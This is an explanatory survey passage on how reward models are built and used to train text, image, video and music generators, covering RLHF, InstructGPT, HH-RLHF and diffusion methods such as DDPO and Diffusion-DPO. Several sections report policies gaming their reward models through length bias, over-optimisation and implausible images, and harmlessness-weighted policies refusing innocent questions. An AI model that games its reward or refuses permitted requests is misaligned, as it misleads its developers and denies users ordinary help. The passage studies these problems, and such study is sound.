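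The results also help explain the copying. The new labellers still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary, and the researchers mostly agreed when they checked this themselves. On Reddit posts, however, simple copying now did poorly. Weak reference summaries therefore seem to explain much of the 2019 result for news, while careless checking is the more likely explanation for Reddit.

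OpenAI measured each model by how often people preferred its summaries to those Reddit users had written for their own posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate the users' summaries. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback did better still, and labellers gave 45% of its summaries the top score of 7, compared with 23% of the users' own. Without training on news summaries, it also summarised news articles nearly as well as a model of the same size that had been trained on them.

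Some of this advantage came from length. The authors' summaries all had between 24 and 48 tokens, and the feedback models learned to write near the upper end, where a summary can include more of the story. Correcting for length lowered their win rate by about five percentage points, to around 65% for the larger model. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over the imitation model of the same size.

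The experiment doesn't show whether comparisons were the best use of the labellers' time. The labellers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, and OpenAI couldn't afford to have them write an equivalent number of good summaries for another model to imitate. Part of the gain might therefore come from careful human work in general, rather than from reward modelling.

### What the summary reward model had learned

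The researchers tested two reward models on several kinds of pairs of summaries. The table shows how often each model, and a separate group of people, chose the summary that counted as better.

| Test | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, compared with labellers' choices | 62.4% | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| A summary and a labeller's improved version of it | 79.4% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
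| Improved versions that are also shorter | – | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| A summary and a copy with the people's roles swapped | 92.9% | 97.2% | – |

The reward models almost always detected when a summary reversed who did what to whom. But when a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model often scored the longer original higher. This matches the policies' drift towards longer summaries.

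Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Neither is an efficient way to remove a systematic error such as a preference for longer outputs.

OpenAI then tested how far it could optimise a policy before the reward model's scores stopped reflecting human preferences. It trained several policies against an earlier version of the reward model, each with a different β, and had labellers compare their summaries with the references. Policies that had drifted a little from the starting model wrote better summaries. As the drift increased, the reward model predicted further improvement, but labellers liked the summaries less and less. At the largest drift, the scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

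One of these policies had reached a KL divergence of 250 from the starting model. For summaries of at most 48 tokens, that is more than five nats per token, so the policy typically chose tokens to which it gave well over a hundred times the probability that the starting model did. The resulting text is very unlike anything in the comparisons. The same decline occurred when the researchers optimised ROUGE, so it is not specific to learned rewards. The discussion of reward hacking covers later work that measured the shape of the curve.

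### From summaries to instructions

With InstructGPT, OpenAI extended the method from one task to whatever its customers asked for. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a model that had only learned to continue text. They hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test, and took most prompts from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. Training had three stages:

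1. Contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings.
3. The imitation model trained against the reward model with PPO, on about 31,000 prompts that needed no labels.

Labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. This result reflects GPT-3's lack of training in following instructions more than the effect of reward modelling. When the two models were both the larger size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given some examples in its prompt.

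InstructGPT was preferred to the imitation model about 73% of the time, a comparison that better isolates the reward model's contribution. Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, so the model hadn't just learned the habits of its own labellers. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

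Training against the reward model also made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension, choosing a sensible continuation of a passage, and translating French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax". The KL penalty offers limited protection because it measures drift only on the prompts used in training, and few customers were asking for these tasks. The researchers greatly reduced the losses by alternating PPO updates with ordinary training on GPT-3's pretraining text, and labellers liked the answers no less.

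### Helpfulness against harmlessness

A single score has to combine everything people want from an answer, and some of those things conflict. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic studied the best-known conflict, between helpfulness and harmlessness. They collected two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In the other, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful one. The two goals often conflicted, because refusing is safe for almost any request but rarely helpful. The researchers trained on a mixture of both sets.

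Their dataset, HH-RLHF, is still in use, and models trained on it can still take the shortcut of refusing. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trained policies with different weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. Policies trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but another one not used in training penalised them. The first model had probably learned to favour refusals without learning when they are appropriate. The problem didn't appear on a dataset of harmful prompts, so testing only on such prompts would have missed it.

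### Checkable rewards

By 2025, human preferences had become one of several sources of reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the output, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running code against tests. Rubric rewards extend this approach to answers that are not simply right or wrong, but they depend heavily on the quality of the model that checks the answers, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* describes training with verifiable or rubric rewards as a standard stage.

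Some developers no longer use a reward model. JetBrains trained its language model Mellum 2 only on prompts whose responses could be checked automatically and unambiguously. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that this avoids a reward model whose noise could obscure the useful signal.

An exact check can still reward a bad answer, as Wang and colleagues found when they trained their model to follow precise instructions. If the prompt asks for a summary within 300 words, a badly written one earns full reward as long as it is short enough. In early experiments, training on such checks undid some of the conversational improvement the model had gained from human preferences. Training on the preference reward had made the model worse at following precise instructions, so developers who want both good conversation and exact compliance need both kinds of reward.

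### Where preference training fits in

NVIDIA and Amazon give opposite reasons for where they put preference training in the sequence of training stages. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA put it first because their reward model favoured answers without padding and repetition, which left more room for useful reasoning within the length limit. During this stage, an 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 71.7% to 89.9% on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and from 56.7% to 67.3% on a set of programming problems. The training prompts included no competitive programming, so the programming gain came from better answers in general rather than from practice.

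Chang and colleagues put preference training last of eight stages. They ordered the stages mainly by how easily a policy could game the reward, to minimise training against the most easily gamed one. Mathematics and coding, which have exact checks, came early. The two teams used different models and data, so their results don't settle which order is better. NVIDIA has since changed its approach. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as the primary stage and preference training as a separate, final one. For the next version, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports using both at once, with each answer scored by whichever checker or reward model suited the prompt.

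Amazon's last training stage applied preference training to a model that had already completed all the others. The model's win rate rose from 83% to 89% on difficult prompts and from 39% to 53% on creative writing. Its scores in mathematics and instruction following, which the team monitored during the run, changed by no more than 1.3 points. A language model judged the responses, so the win rates are indirect evidence of what people would prefer. In creative writing, the finished model still had a lower win rate than the version of the same base model that its original developer released, which reached 60%.

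The choice of prompts made a large difference. Chang and colleagues tried a varied set of complex instructions, but the reward model couldn't score the answers consistently. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They settled on 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF after removing examples with missing or broken replies, because the unfiltered set had made the model worse at coding. They also added a penalty for overlong answers.

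### Who or what supplies the judgement

In recent systems, human judgements often reach the policy indirectly. Amazon, for example, collected no new judgements and used a public reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. It took only the prompts from HH-RLHF and ignored the human choices that came with them. The final model's preferences therefore came, through the reward model, from another team's labellers and the language models that extended their work.

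NVIDIA still collects new preference data but increasingly relies on reward models that write an assessment. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), such a model compares every pair of answers to the same prompt. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, the reward model compares each answer with a fixed reply from another company's model and averages its scores on several rubric criteria.

NVIDIA used this reward to train a specialist model for conversation, the "alignment teacher", alongside others for reasoning, software and vision. The final model then learned from all of them by writing its own answers. For each answer, the relevant specialist's probabilities determined which tokens became more or less likely. The alignment teacher supplied these probabilities for 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second. Preference training was therefore a substantial part of the process, although the share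 of prompts is only a rough measure of its influence.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, has moved further from the original method. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check, and has stopped using reward models that output only a score. For other tasks, the policy itself judges answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small set of human annotations. However, because the same network writes and judges the answers, errors it can't recognise in its own work may go unpenalised.

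Written principles can also reduce the number of human comparisons. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people choose a list of principles and a language model uses them to compare pairs of answers. The model's choices replace human labels for harmlessness.

It is hard to tell how common each approach is among the largest commercial systems. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) concludes that most providers still depend heavily on human preference training but disclose little about how they do it. Detailed accounts come mainly from developers who release their models' weights, and companies with more money for human labels may use those labels differently.

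## Building reward models for images, video and sound

Most of the procedure for text carries over to pictures, including pairwise comparisons, a pretrained backbone and the Bradley-Terry loss. The network has to process both the picture and the prompt, because a model given only a picture of a dog could score how good it looks but not whether it matches what the user asked for.

People can also choose between two pictures at a glance, whereas choosing between two summaries takes some reading. Their choice combines how attractive a picture is, how well it matches the prompt and whether the scene is physically plausible. Suppose the prompt asks for two horses drinking from a river. One picture has beautiful light but shows three horses. The other shows two, one of them with five legs. A vote for either picture doesn't reveal which quality decided it. The scorer has to infer this from thousands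 of other votes, and it learns whatever trade-off the judges made.

### Who judged the pictures

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, avoided the trade-off by asking labellers only whether an image matched its prompt. They used Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make about 27,000 images from simple prompts that specified a colour, a background or the number of objects. Labellers marked 70% of the images good when the prompt specified a colour, but only 34% when it specified a number.

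Lee and colleagues trained a small network on single images rather than pairs, teaching it to output 1 for a good image and 0 for a bad one. Its input came from CLIP, a pair of networks that give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. To make the score depend on the prompt, they also gave the network a good image with its original prompt, such as "red dog", and several altered ones, such as "blue dog" and "green dog", and trained it to pick the original. Good-or-bad labels work when the right answer is clear, but the researchers expected rankings to be more useful for artistic prompts.

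For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked trained annotators to rank four to nine images per prompt. They instructed the annotators generally to put fidelity and harmlessness before match to the prompt, unless one image matched clearly better and was only slightly worse on the other two criteria. The reward model therefore learned priorities that the researchers had chosen in advance.

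For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app where people typed their own prompts and chose between two images or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one. The scorer trained on these choices is called PickScore.

Two later scorers belong to the Human Preference Score (HPS) series. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) returned to using contractors' judgements. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) used 9 to 19 annotators for most pairs and added the choices of Midjourney users.

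| Scorer | Judges | Judgements | Pretrained backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Labellers | About 27,000 images, marked good or bad | CLIP |
| ImageReward | Trained annotators | 136,892 pairs | BLIP |
| PickScore | Users of a web app | 583,747 pairs | CLIP |
| HPSv2 | 57 contractors | 798,090 pairs | CLIP |
| HPSv3 | Annotators and Midjourney users | 1.17 million pairs | Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters |

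CLIP processes the picture and the prompt separately and compares them only at the end. BLIP lets the two interact inside the network, which seems to help. In the *ImageReward* experiments, BLIP trained on 1,000 prompts was about as accurate as CLIP trained on 8,000 (63.1% and 63.0%).

Hired judges don't know what users had in mind when they wrote their prompts. PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, against 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for guessing. A prediction got half credit if either it or the user's answer, but not both, was a tie. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance superhuman, but they point out that the experts didn't know the user's intention. The experts were also the researchers' friends and colleagues, and with 500 test pairs the gap between PickScore and the experts could be due to chance.

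### How the sample shapes the score

Much early preference data used prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection written by Stable Diffusion users. Wu and colleagues found that about 15% of these prompts named the illustrator Greg Rutkowski and 28.5% mentioned the art site ArtStation. These names only help generators that were trained on them. Some prompts also asked for contradictory styles, such as a hyperrealist Renaissance oil painting, which made it hard to judge how well an image matched its prompt. ImageReward took all its prompts from DiffusionDB. For HPSv2, ChatGPT rewrote DiffusionDB prompts as single plain sentences, but the collection still left out entire uses of image generators, such as logos and graphic design.

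In Pick-a-Pic, the imbalance is in the prompts. According to Wu and colleagues, prompts that occur more than 50 times make up under 5% of the distinct prompts but 34.9% of the examples. To compensate, PickScore's training gives less weight to each example from a frequent prompt. PickScore also tends to choose prettier images than plain CLIP does, sometimes even when they match the prompt less well.

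Users' tastes also differ, and a single score averages over them. Pick-a-Pic records an anonymous identifier for each user, which allowed *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) to fit separate rewards for the 631 users with the most comparisons. Public votes can provide much more data than Pick-a-Pic did. Arena has trained an image reward model on about 5 million votes.

The choice of generators affects how hard the comparisons are. In the HPSv2 test data, annotators agreed 93% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65% of the time when comparing two versions of Stable Diffusion. A scorer can therefore get high accuracy on a test with many unequal pairs even if it is poor at ranking similar images from one good generator.

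The next table gives the accuracy that Ma and colleagues report on the test data of four projects. HPDv2 and HPDv3 are the datasets used to train HPSv2 and HPSv3.

| Scorer | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward | HPDv3 | HPDv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without preference training | 60.8% | 57.1% | 48.6% | 65.1% |
| ImageReward | 61.1% | 65.1% | 58.6% | 74.0% |
| PickScore | 70.5% | 61.6% | 65.6% | 79.8% |
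| HPSv2 | 63.8% | 65.7% | 65.3% | 83.3% |
| HPSv3 | 72.8% | 66.8% | 76.9% | 85.4% |

PickScore and HPSv2 each beat the other on data from its own project. Two of ImageReward's annotators agreed only 65.3% of the time, so the low figures in the ImageReward column don't mean that the scorers are poor. The 2023 scorers did much worse on HPDv3, which includes images from newer generators, than on HPDv2.

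Most of HPSv3's lead on HPDv3 comes from its backbone. When Ma and colleagues trained CLIP on their data, it reached only 63.5%, and a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL reached 66.3%. HPSv3 also predicts a range of plausible scores for each image instead of a single number, to make training less sensitive to doubtful labels. This added 0.6 points on HPDv3 and 2.2 on Pick-a-Pic.

The HPSv3 data also includes real photographs as examples of very good images. An older aesthetic scorer selected the top 10% in each category, so HPSv3 may have inherited some of that scorer's preferences. For the annotated part of the training data, the team kept only pairs with more than 95% confidence between annotators. This removes careless labels, but also pairs on which careful people's tastes differ.

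None of these tests isolates physical plausibility. For *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs in which one image had a visible fault, such as a duplicated limb or a distorted object, and the other had none. HPSv2 preferred the faultless image in only 53% of pairs, close to chance, and ImageReward did so in 68%, counting ties as half. A generator trained against HPSv2 can therefore earn high scores for anatomically impossible bodies, and it also tends to produce over-saturated images.

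### HPSv3++: adjusting the score to the generator

Even HPSv3's training images came mostly from generators that newer ones have surpassed. *HPSv3++* (2026) gives examples in which HPSv3 scored poor or off-topic images above good ones from stronger generators. HPSv3 also became worse at distinguishing images as reinforcement learning made a generator's outputs more alike. In one run, the standard deviation of its scores for images generated from the same prompt fell from 1.07 to 0.82.

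The researchers first collected new judgements. They used Qwen-Image, a strong recent generator, to produce six images for each of about 185,000 prompts. Annotators picked the best and worst of the six, judging match to the prompt and visual quality separately. Because all six images came from the same generator, the scorer couldn't succeed by recognising which generator was better. It has the same task in reinforcement learning, where it compares several outputs of one model.

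Cleaning reduced the data from about 309,000 pairs to 212,000. Among other checks, the team dropped a label if both HPSv3 and a general vision-language model disagreed with the human annotator. This catches careless labels, but it discards cases where a person noticed something both models missed, and those cases are the most useful for training a better scorer. The test pairs come from the same cleaned dataset, so accuracy on them is probably somewhat inflated.

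Training has two stages. The first adds the new judgements without erasing what HPSv3 had learned. At each step, the researchers compute the gradient g from new data and the gradient h from old data. A negative inner product g·h means that the two conflict, and the update then uses

g − (g·h / ‖h‖²) h

which removes the part of the new gradient that works against the old data.

In the second stage, the scorer also receives an estimate of the generator's capability, which a small network infers from the images, and a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how far the generator's reinforcement learning has progressed. These inputs adjust the scorer's internal values, so the same image can score differently at different stages of training.

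This stage reuses the labelled pairs for visual quality and adds about 54,000 groups of unlabelled images from weak and strong generators and from successive points in training. For the unlabelled groups, the loss encourages a wider spread of scores within each prompt, especially for strong generators and late training. The reasoning is that a scorer's scores vary more on familiar kinds of images. After the first stage, for example, the standard deviation of scores had doubled from 2.79 to 5.63 on Qwen-Image outputs but had hardly changed on those from an old version of Stable Diffusion.

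HPSv3++ reached 86.7% on HPDv3, up from 76.9% for HPSv3. On its own test data, it scored 79.1% for visual quality and 88.1% for match to the prompt, compared with about 75% and 73% for HPSv3. It was slightly worse than HPSv3 on the older ImageReward and Pick-a-Pic tests.

It is unclear why accuracy on HPDv3 improved. It was only 76.5% after the first stage, so the whole gain came from the second, which added no human judgements. Stretching all the scores evenly can't change which of two images scores higher, and it wouldn't help GRPO either, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Accuracy was 77.8% when the researchers trained the capability estimator to recognise the source generator and then froze it, but 86.7% when the estimator started from random values and learned along with the rest of the model. *HPSv3++* doesn't establish what the estimator learned in the second case.

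The researchers also trained Qwen-Image against each scorer and had 12 annotators compare the results on 100 prompts. The annotators preferred the HPSv3++ version in 77.5% of comparisons. For another generator, FLUX.1-dev, two automatic measures of match to the prompt ranked the two versions differently. The HPSv3++ version scored higher on GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects appear as described (0.90 against 0.83). It scored lower on CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how similar the picture and the prompt are (0.246 against 0.263), and both versions were down from 0.271 before training. With more cautious training settings, the visible differences between the two scorers' results were smaller.

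### DiT-Reward: using an image generator as the judge

Text reward models usually start from a copy or close relative of the policy, while image reward models start from separate networks such as CLIP. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a scorer from an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. This diffusion model turns random noise into a picture over many small steps. It works on a compressed version of the picture, called the *latent*, which its transformer combines with the prompt. The network must have learned something about how pictures and prompts match to be able to draw what a prompt describes.

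DiT-Reward scores an image as follows:

1. It compresses the image into a latent and mixes in 0.5% random noise, because the generator learned from noisy latents.
2. It passes the latent and the prompt through the generator's transformer, which has 38 layers and about 8 billion parameters.
3. It reads the internal values for the image at four of the layers and averages each set over all positions in the picture.
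4. A small network converts these averages into a score.

Yang and colleagues trained their scorer with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same mixture of data as HPSv3. It reached 77.6% on HPDv3, 85.6% on HPDv2 and 67.0% on the ImageReward test, each less than one point ahead of HPSv3. They also report a lead on Pick-a-Pic, with 66.7% against 65.1%, but the HPSv3 figure comes from their own re-test, and Ma and colleagues had reported 72.8%. On present evidence, the two scorers are about equally accurate.

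A more informative test froze the generator and trained only the small network at the end. Accuracy on HPDv3 was still 72.3%, slightly above the 71.5% of a fully trained scorer built on a 2.5-billion-parameter generator, so much of the information needed to predict preferences was already in the large generator. This information was easiest to extract from the middle and later layers. Accuracy rose from 58.7% for a scorer that read only the first layer to 72.0% for one that read layer 24.

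The design also saves time when the policy uses the same kind of latent, because DiT-Reward can score the latent before the policy turns it into a picture. Scoring then takes 54 milliseconds per image, compared with 89 for HPSv3. When DiT-Reward starts from a finished picture, it takes 154 milliseconds.

Yang and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large against each scorer and had GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash rate the images out of 10. Averaged over 18 points in training, GPT-5's ratings were 7.41 for the policy trained with DiT-Reward and 7.18 for the one trained with HPSv3, compared with 7.29 for the original generator. By GPT-5's ratings, then, training with HPSv3 made the generator slightly worse. Gemini's average ratings were 7.02 and 6.61, both above its 6.53 for the original generator. DiT-Reward's advantage came from realism, detail and visual quality, but its policy followed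 prompts slightly less well late in training. Both policies eventually showed visible reward hacking.

### Video

A video can consist of attractive frames and still move in jerky or impossible ways, so a single overall vote mixes even more qualities than it does for a picture. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had annotators compare two videos for the same prompt, judging visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt separately. They collected about 182,000 comparisons and trained a model, VideoReward, to score each quality.

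VideoReward uses a small vision-language model that processes the video first and then the prompt. It computes the scores for visual quality and motion before it reaches the prompt, so the prompt's wording can't influence them. It computes the third score after processing both. In the researchers' tests, VideoReward predicted human choices significantly better than earlier video scorers. Separate scores can also reveal when a generator gets sharper frames by hardly moving anything, which an overall score might hide.

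### Music

*MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) applied preference training to MusicLM, Google's model for generating music from text. Users of a public version received two clips for each prompt and could mark the one they preferred, which produced about 300,000 comparisons. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and used it to train MusicLM. They trained a second version with rewards for audio quality and for how well the music matched the prompt, which they developed with the help of selected raters. A third version was trained with these rewards and the one learned from users' choices.

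Listeners preferred all three versions to the original MusicLM, and liked the one trained with both kinds of reward best. Match to the prompt and audio quality explained only part of their preferences, so a scorer built from these two criteria alone would miss some of what people like in music. Users' comparisons can capture more of it without anyone having to describe it.

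## Training image generators against a reward model

PPO and GRPO use the probability of each output. For text, this is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes some of it in each of about 50 steps. Many sequences of half-finished images can lead to the same final image, so that image's probability is a sum over all those sequences, which nobody can compute exactly.

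Developers usually score only the finished image, because scorers such as ImageReward were trained on finished images. They then have to use that single score to train all 50 generation steps.

One way to avoid both problems is to generate a set of images, score them, and continue ordinary training on them with more weight on the high-scoring ones. Lee and colleagues did this for Stable Diffusion with their good-or-bad scorer. But ordinary diffusion training minimises the error in predicting noise, which is only loosely related to an image's probability. The generator also learns only from images it could already produce.

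### Treating each denoising step as an action

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treated each denoising step as a separate action. In each step, the network predicts an average for the next, slightly cleaner image, and the sampler adds random noise of a known size. The next image therefore follows a normal distribution, and the probability density of a single step is easy to compute. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), repeats three operations:

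1. Generate 256 images and store all the intermediate versions.
2. Score the finished images, and compare each score with the running average for its prompt.
3. Make every step that led to an above-average image more probable, and every step that led to a below-average image less probable.

Suppose the network predicted 0.50 for one value in an intermediate image and the sampler drew 0.53. Training moves the prediction towards 0.53 if the finished picture scores well and away from 0.53 if it scores badly. The updates have to be very small, so DDPO uses PPO's clipping with a limit of 0.01% on the change in a step's probability, instead of the usual 20%.

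DDPO needs only a numerical score for each image, so the reward can even be the image's file size. In one experiment, a vision-language model described each image, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The prompts combined 45 animals with three activities. At first the generator never produced "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have given it nothing to learn from. It improved by training on easier prompts at the same time. Nearly all the images also became more cartoon-like, though no one had requested that style.

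Training takes a lot of computation, mainly because it needs so many images. A run with 50,000 images took about four hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. When the reward was a predictor that rates beauty from 1 to 10, DDPO reached an average score of 7.4 after 50,000 images of common animals. The original model's pictures of a wolf averaged 5.95. The 7.4 figure comes from *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023), which reports corrected results obtained from DDPO's developers because the published ones came from a faulty implementation.

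In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) independently developed nearly the same method and added a KL penalty. The KL divergence between two models' finished images is as hard to compute as the images' probabilities. Fan and colleagues proved that it can't exceed the sum of the divergences at the individual steps, so they penalised that sum. When both models add the same amount of noise, each term is the squared distance between their predictions, divided by twice the noise variance.

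Training on 104 prompts raised the average ImageReward score from 0.22 to 0.55, while a separate aesthetic score stayed about the same (5.39 and 5.43). In a test with four prompts, eight raters preferred the quality and prompt match of DPOK's images to those of images from reward-weighted training on the same number of images. Training also corrected the original model's tendency to produce pictures related to Four Roses whiskey for the prompt "Four roses".

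It isn't clear that the penalty was necessary. Fan and colleagues found that without it, a model trained to draw a green rabbit could produce over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. But Black and colleagues trained on the same four prompts without a penalty and got higher scores, though the aesthetic score for one prompt began to fall within 25,000 images. They used only checkpoints from before the pictures visibly deteriorated, which requires someone to look at the pictures.

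### Passing the scorer's gradient back

DDPO uses only the overall score of each picture. If the scorer is a neural network, developers can also compute how a small change to each pixel would change the score. Because the denoising steps are network calculations too, developers can then use the chain rule to compute how changes to the generator's weights would change the score.

Xu and colleagues used this idea in ReFL, which they introduced with ImageReward. ReFL stops denoising at a random late step, predicts the clean image in a single step and scores the prediction. It then passes the gradient back through that prediction step only.

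Clark and colleagues' method, DRaFT, completes the image before scoring it. Passing the gradient through all 50 steps needs a lot of memory, because the calculation uses the network's internal values from every step. To save memory, they stored only each step's input and recomputed the rest when needed. They also kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of added ones, called a LoRA adapter.

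Even then, gradients through the full chain could grow out of control, and using only the last few steps worked better. Using the last step alone gave the best result for a given amount of computing. Training on that step also affects the earlier ones, because all the steps use the same network. Another variant adds fresh noise to the finished image several times and averages the resulting gradients. It learned about twice as fast as ReFL.

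On Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the same 45 animals and aesthetic predictor, DRaFT raised the score it was trained on more than 200 times as fast as DDPO. Its pictures improved at first but then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring image. A method that raises the score faster also reaches the scorer's errors sooner. Clark and colleagues see some use in this, since it helps developers find and fix a scorer's weaknesses. Developers can scale the adapter down after training to get a model between the original and the trained one.

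Gradient methods don't work with every reward. A file size or another model's yes-or-no output has no usable gradient, so developers have to replace it with a smooth approximation or use reinforcement learning instead.

### Diffusion-DPO

Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO, which trains on pairs of images without a reward model. The DPO loss uses the probabilities of both outputs under the policy and the reference model, but these are intractable to compute for diffusion models.

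The method considers the whole denoising path instead of just the finished image, because a path's probability is the product of its steps. But datasets store only the finished images, and working backwards from an image to the path that produced it is intractable as well. Diffusion-DPO therefore makes an approximation:

1. Take a preferred image A and a rejected image B, and pick a random noise level.
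2. Add fresh random noise to both, as in ordinary diffusion training.
3. Have the policy and the reference model predict the noise that was added.
4. Compare their squared errors, which stand in for the missing probabilities.

With E for the policy's error and E₀ for the reference model's, the loss is

−log σ( βT [ (E₀(A) − E(A)) − (E₀(B) − E(B)) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, T the number of steps and β the strength of the pull towards the reference model. Suppose the policy's error is 0.100 on A and 0.121 on B, and the reference model's is 0.101 and 0.120. The bracket is then 0.002. If βT is 1,000, the formula gives A an 88% chance of being preferred. As with text, the loss can fall even when the policy gets worse at both images.

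Diffusion-DPO needs no new images for training. In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) used it to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 851,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic. The average PickScore rose from 20.65 to 21.03 and HPSv3 from 5.98 to 6.80. When they repeated the training on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, both scores rose again, but a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.09 to 3.96.

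Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, point out that this approximation uses fresh noise unrelated to the noise that the image came from, so the policy trains on states that its own denoising might never reach. They therefore store the original noise with every image. In flow models, the path from noise to image is nearly straight, so a simple mixture of the two gives a good estimate of any point along it. Public preference datasets don't contain the original noise, so the team had to generate new images, which they labelled with a scorer.

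Diffusion-DPO also spreads each judgement evenly over the whole image and every step. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot with the number 42 on its chest. One image may be preferred only because its number is legible, yet most of the update goes to the background and pose. *ToPO* gives more weight to places and steps where the reference model's errors on the two images differ, especially if those places correspond to words in the prompt. In a blind test, raters preferred the reweighted version to Diffusion-DPO in 63.3% to 70.7% of comparisons. The weights show where two images differ, which isn't always why someone chose one of them, but the result suggests that this rough estimate works better than equal weighting.

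### Online training for flow models

Many newer generators, including FLUX, are flow models. At each point on the path from noise to image, the network predicts a *velocity*, the direction and speed at which the image should change. The sampler follows these predictions without adding noise, so the starting noise determines the picture. DDPO can't be applied directly to this sampler because it works by making steps more or less probable, and each step here has only one possible outcome.

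Flow-GRPO restores randomness by adding noise at every step during training, as Liu, He and Li (2026) describe in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, a survey of the method and its successors. A correction keeps the process equivalent on average to the original one. The generator produces a group of images for each prompt, GRPO compares their scores, and every step in generating an image receives the same advantage. To save time, training uses fewer steps per image than normal generation.

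Flow-GRPO raised accuracy on GenEval, which checks whether images contain the requested objects, from 63% to 95%. It also raised accuracy in rendering text from 59% to 92%. Software can check both tasks, so these gains are better evidence that the method can optimise a reward than evidence that people will like the pictures.

Giving every step the same credit is wasteful, because early steps settle the layout and late steps fill in the details. One successor, DenseGRPO, predicts the finished image after each step and credits the step with the change in score. Another, TreeGRPO, splits the path into branches at selected steps, so that differences in the final scores show which choice was better. According to the survey, TreeGRPO made training 2.4 times as fast with no loss of quality.

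DiffusionNFT does without step probabilities altogether. It generates images with an ordinary sampler, scores them, and converts each score into a weight r between 0 and 1. It then adds noise to the finished images, as in ordinary training, and the network predicts the velocity again. For an image with r = 1, the network learns the velocity that leads to that image. For an image with r = 0, it learns to move its prediction the opposite way. In the simplest setting, the loss for a single image is lowest at

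new prediction = old prediction + (2r − 1) × (image's velocity − old prediction)

An average image, with r = 0.5, therefore changes nothing. The method needs new images throughout training but doesn't have to store their paths. The scorer can be anything that returns a number. The largest test of the method with real users comes from Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard for image generators.

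### The Arena recipe

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained FLUX.2-dev, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They combined a preference score with rubric scores as follows:

1. *Choose prompts.* A language model filtered real users' requests down to 10,000 clear, detailed prompts. An early run on 100,000 unfiltered ones gave worse results.
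2. *Train a preference scorer.* The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model, built on a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model, to about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators.
3. *Check for requested content.* A language model turned each prompt into yes-or-no questions, 18 on average. During training, a second model answered them for every image. If the answer to "Are there skulls in the image?" is no, the question about their size also counts as failed.
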